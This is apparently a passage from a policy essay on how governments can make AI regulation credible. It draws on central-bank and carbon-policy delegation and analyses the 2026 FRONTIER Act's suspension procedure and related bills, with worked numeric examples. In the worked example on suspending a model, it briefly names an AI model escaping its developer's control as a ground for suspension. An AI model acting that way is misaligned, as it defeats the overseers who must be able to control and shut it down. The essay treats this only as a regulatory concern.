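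The classic argument for delegation concerns central banks. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, shows that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. That dislike should have a limit, however, because a banker who cared only about inflation would respond too little to large economic shocks.

Barro and Gordon's example of calm periods and emergencies, where b is 1 or 3, can illustrate this. People form their expectations before they know which is coming. A banker who gives inflation a weight of w, compared with society's 1, chooses inflation of b/w, and the average cost to society is

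2.5/w² − 1/w,

which is lowest when w is 5.

Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, adds an escape clause, a provision that states in advance when and how a rule may be suspended. The government may overrule and dismiss the central banker, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. Suppose the banker aims for zero inflation and the penalty is 2. In calm periods the government would gain only 0.5 by overruling the banker, so it does not. In an emergency it would gain 4.5, so the banker raises inflation to 1, which reduces the government's possible gain to 2, equal to the penalty, and keeps the job.

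| Arrangement | Inflation in calm periods | Inflation in emergencies | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Zero inflation always | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banker with a weight of 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Banker who aims for zero, overruling costs 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Ideal rule, if people believed it | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

An AI agency with a similar design would set testing standards and decide on suspensions. A minister could overrule it, but only by signing a public order and defending it in the legislature. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann explains such commitments through "audience costs", the support a government loses among people who see it break a commitment. The order would therefore have to be public, because few people would see a private letter.

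A regulator needs to be independent in practice as well as in law. Trillas and Montoya, in *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, studied telecoms regulators in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries and found that measuring only legal independence gives a partly misleading picture of how independent a regulator is. They also found that legal and practical independence together increased the reach of telephone networks. A strong statute would likewise give an AI agency little independence if the president could dismiss its head at will or cut its budget after an unwelcome finding. It would also have to hire from a small group of experts, many of whom work for the companies it would regulate.

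An escape clause can also defeat its own purpose if firms control the condition that triggers it, as in the earlier example of self-fulfilling delay. Late publication of official standards would be a safer condition, though companies have some influence over that too.

### The precedent of carbon policy

Carbon policy is the closest precedent for AI safety rules that has been worked out in detail. A government may announce a high carbon tax so that firms invest in cleaner equipment. In *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, Mash, Helm and Hepburn (2003) point out that once firms have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices, redistribute income or win votes. Firms that foresee this do not invest. *Credible Carbon Policy* (2003), by the same three economists, draws on the example of central banks and proposes an independent agency. Governments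 face the same temptation to relax strict AI duties after some developers have paid to meet them.

Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012), in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, trace uncertainty about carbon policy to strategic behaviour between governments and firms, learning about damage and costs, and political volatility. These correspond closely to time inconsistency, new information and changes of government. They review three remedies, which they call palliative. A legislature can pass a long-term framework, delegate to a carbon agency, or give investors financial stakes in the emissions market that would lose value if the policy weakened. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, they add that a commitment device must give future governments their own reasons to comply.

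Governments have delegated less than these economists proposed. Britain created its Committee on Climate Change in 2008, but the committee only advises on targets and monitors progress, while ministers decide how to meet them. The Bank of England, by contrast, sets interest rates itself to meet an inflation target the government gives it. After carbon prices crashed in the European Union, some reformers wanted to put the market under an independent authority. *After Monetary Policy, Climate Policy* (Grosjean, Acworth and colleagues, 2014) analyses that debate. The EU instead chose a reserve that automatically withdraws permits when the number in circulation passes a published figure.

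Ministers may have been reluctant because carbon prices affect household bills, and voters expect elected politicians to answer for those bills. AI suspensions affect fewer people directly, which should make them easier to delegate. But AI risk has no unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon, so an AI agency would have to rely more on judgement.

### Published triggers and review dates

Like the carbon reserve, a published trigger states in advance what a given measurement will require. For example, a developer would have to meet a stated security standard before releasing a model that could complete a given share of a set of cyberattack exercises. A developer could test its own model and plan accordingly, and officials would find it harder to single out a company they disliked.

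Existing laws mostly use computing power as a proxy for capability, as does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department would review the threshold at least every two years. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations, which would protect firms from surprises. However, Commerce could not lower the threshold, only raise it. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with computing power below the threshold, the bill would not cover that model until Congress changed the law.

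Triggers based on capability avoid that problem, but developers can game a published test. The government could publish the pass mark and some sample exercises, keep the real ones secret and let an outside panel confirm each result. Even then, a trigger will miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

A fixed review date lets firms know when the rules might change. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, with the ban expiring unless Congress renewed it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Automatic expiry forces a legislature to reconsider a rule it might otherwise neglect. But the protection shrinks as the date approaches. A company that began a project in the third year could count on less than one year of it. A scheduled review with no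 expiry, followed by a guaranteed notice period before any change, would give every project the same minimum warning.

### Contracts and compensation

Governments can also promise money. Many have offered wind and solar farms a feed-in tariff, a fixed price for their electricity over a set number of years. Hirth, in a thesis on the time inconsistency of climate policy, notes that these tariffs create property rights, which owners can defend in court. Governments can still break the promise, as Spain did when it cut payments to existing plants after the financial crisis. Foreign investors won many of the arbitration claims that followed.

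For AI, a government could promise to refund firms that prepared early if it later dropped the rule. In the waiting example, a refund of 5 would reduce the average cost of early preparation to 10 − 5(1 − p), where p is the chance of enforcement. The firm would then prepare early if p were above about 45%, rather than 62.5%. With a full refund, the average cost would be 10p, which is less than the 16p average cost of waiting, so the firm would prepare early if there were any chance of enforcement.

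The refund also raises κ. If 15 firms had prepared, dropping the rule would cost the government 150. The government would have to pay even if new evidence showed that the rule was a mistake, and firms would have reason to exaggerate their costs. The refund should therefore cover only audited spending on that particular rule, and exclude security and general testing, which keep their value if the rule is dropped.

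### International agreements

If a government makes a commitment by treaty, other governments would also object to a breach. The EU's founding treaties contain a clause meant to stop members from taking on one another's debts, but it was not enough when a crisis made compliance very expensive. Barthélemy and Mengus cite the clause as an example of limited commitment because it did not completely rule out bailouts in the euro area.

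An AI agreement could require each government to give notice and reasons before cutting off foreign customers, which would help countries like Britain. Shared minimum duties would also weaken a developer's threat to leave, since it would face similar duties elsewhere. But changing a treaty usually requires every party's consent, which is slow for a technology that changes within months, and the most powerful members may withdraw. A long notice period for withdrawal would at least give firms time to adjust.

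### Worked example: suspending a dangerous model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act combines several of these devices. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute in one of several listed ways, such as by helping to develop a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

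| Stage | What the Secretary must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | State a preliminary basis, and give notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent | Lapses after at most 45 days |
| Hearing, if the developer applies within 10 days | Share the evidence and show that it supports the order | Decision within 30 days of the application |
| Final order | Make a written finding with facts and reasons | Lapses after 90 days |
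| Renewal | Make a new finding on the facts at that time | At most 90 days each |

Every order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it when those conditions are met. Congress receives a copy within three days. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

These limits make a developer more willing to build. Suppose again that a model costs 60 to build and would earn 100, spread evenly over 180 days. A 45-day suspension at launch would reduce its earnings to 75, so the developer would build even if it were certain to be suspended. A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days and reduce earnings to 25. The developer would build if it thought the chance of this was about 53% or less, compared with 40% for a permanent shutdown.

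The limits should also encourage disclosure. If a 45-day suspension costs a quarter as much as the shutdown in the earlier disclosure example, the threshold for staying silent rises from 12.5% to 50%.

The bill removes several temptations. An official would have to give reasons for suspending a model and could not leave it offline through inertia, because the order would lapse. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Holding out for unrelated concessions would also be harder, since the order must specify what the developer has to do. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes section 8 as the only means by which any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on this ground, and the text explicitly names the President.

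Other temptations remain:

- **Choosing another ground.** The exclusivity clause covers only imminent catastrophic risk. A government that said it feared foreign espionage could still try to use export controls.
- **Short suspensions.** Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it. The June 2026 controls lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of that length would have ended without a court ever considering its merits.
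- **Informal requests.** A company that agrees to delay a release has no order to challenge.
- **Doing nothing.** The Secretary could decline to suspend a dangerous model. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider the report.

Congress could close some of these gaps. It could have a panel of judges with technical advisers review provisional orders within ten days, and it could require officials to record informal requests and send Congress the records. Extending the exclusivity clause to every national security ground would be riskier, because the government may need to act against a spy or a foreign buyer when no catastrophe is imminent.

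### The case for keeping options open

The strongest reason for a government not to bind itself now is that nobody knows which rules will be right. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, assumes that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that governments will eventually have to regulate it. It also assumes that how to regulate it is very uncertain and that competent institutions take a long time to build. It concludes that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later.

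They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government capacity to test models, voluntary security standards, information sharing with allies, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers. Given the stakes, they consider almost any measure that improves the odds of a good outcome worth the cost.

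A small calculation shows the value of waiting. Suppose a binding rule is worth 10 if it proves right and −20 if it proves wrong. If the government waits a year, it will learn which, and a correct rule adopted then will be worth 7. Binding now is better only if

10p − 20(1 − p) > 7p, so p > 87%, approximately,

where p is the chance that the rule is right. Few AI rules would pass that test. But suppose an escape clause limited the loss from a wrong rule to 4. The threshold would then fall to about 57%, so good design weakens the case for waiting.

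Early rules may also favour established companies, which have the lawyers to shape them and the money to comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that match industry practice became law. A federal statute modelled on those laws could lock in the leading companies' current practices and stop states from demanding more. The FRONTIER Act exempts small developers from its heaviest duties, which helps newcomers but does not stop large companies from influencing the standard.

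These objections are persuasive against fixing technical requirements for a decade, but much weaker against fixing the procedure officials must follow. Winter and Bullock want agencies with flexible powers, but developers will hesitate to show their models to an agency that can use those powers without limits. Requiring written findings and time limits would still leave the agency free to change its mind about the risks. The extra staff and testing capacity that Winter and Bullock recommend would help the agency produce those findings faster.

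### Proposals for a federal statute

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted another statement that called it "a giveaway to the AI industry".

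The sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, then narrowed the ban on state laws to the subjects the federal rules would cover: transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting. But they also removed the ban's expiry date. They introduced the bill on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The changes won over some doubters. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now backs the bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date, though Purser still wanted improvements.

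The main disagreement is over who should check the developers. Under the bill, developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor licensed by the government. The auditors would have to show that they were independent of the industry, but they would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. The immunity would attract auditors to a risky business but give them less reason to be thorough.

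Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to do the assessments until a healthy private market exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent. It also warns about a proposed framework under which developers could release a model if the government's testers missed their deadline. The testing requirement would then depend on the testers' capacity, so a later government could weaken it by cutting their budget, without changing the law.

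Other bills would give the government different powers:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsor it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026).
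- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers above a computing threshold submit models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains.
- A Senate draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September, but had published no text, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

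Each proposal has support from both parties, but none had become law by early December 2026, and Trump still opposed federal legislation. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.
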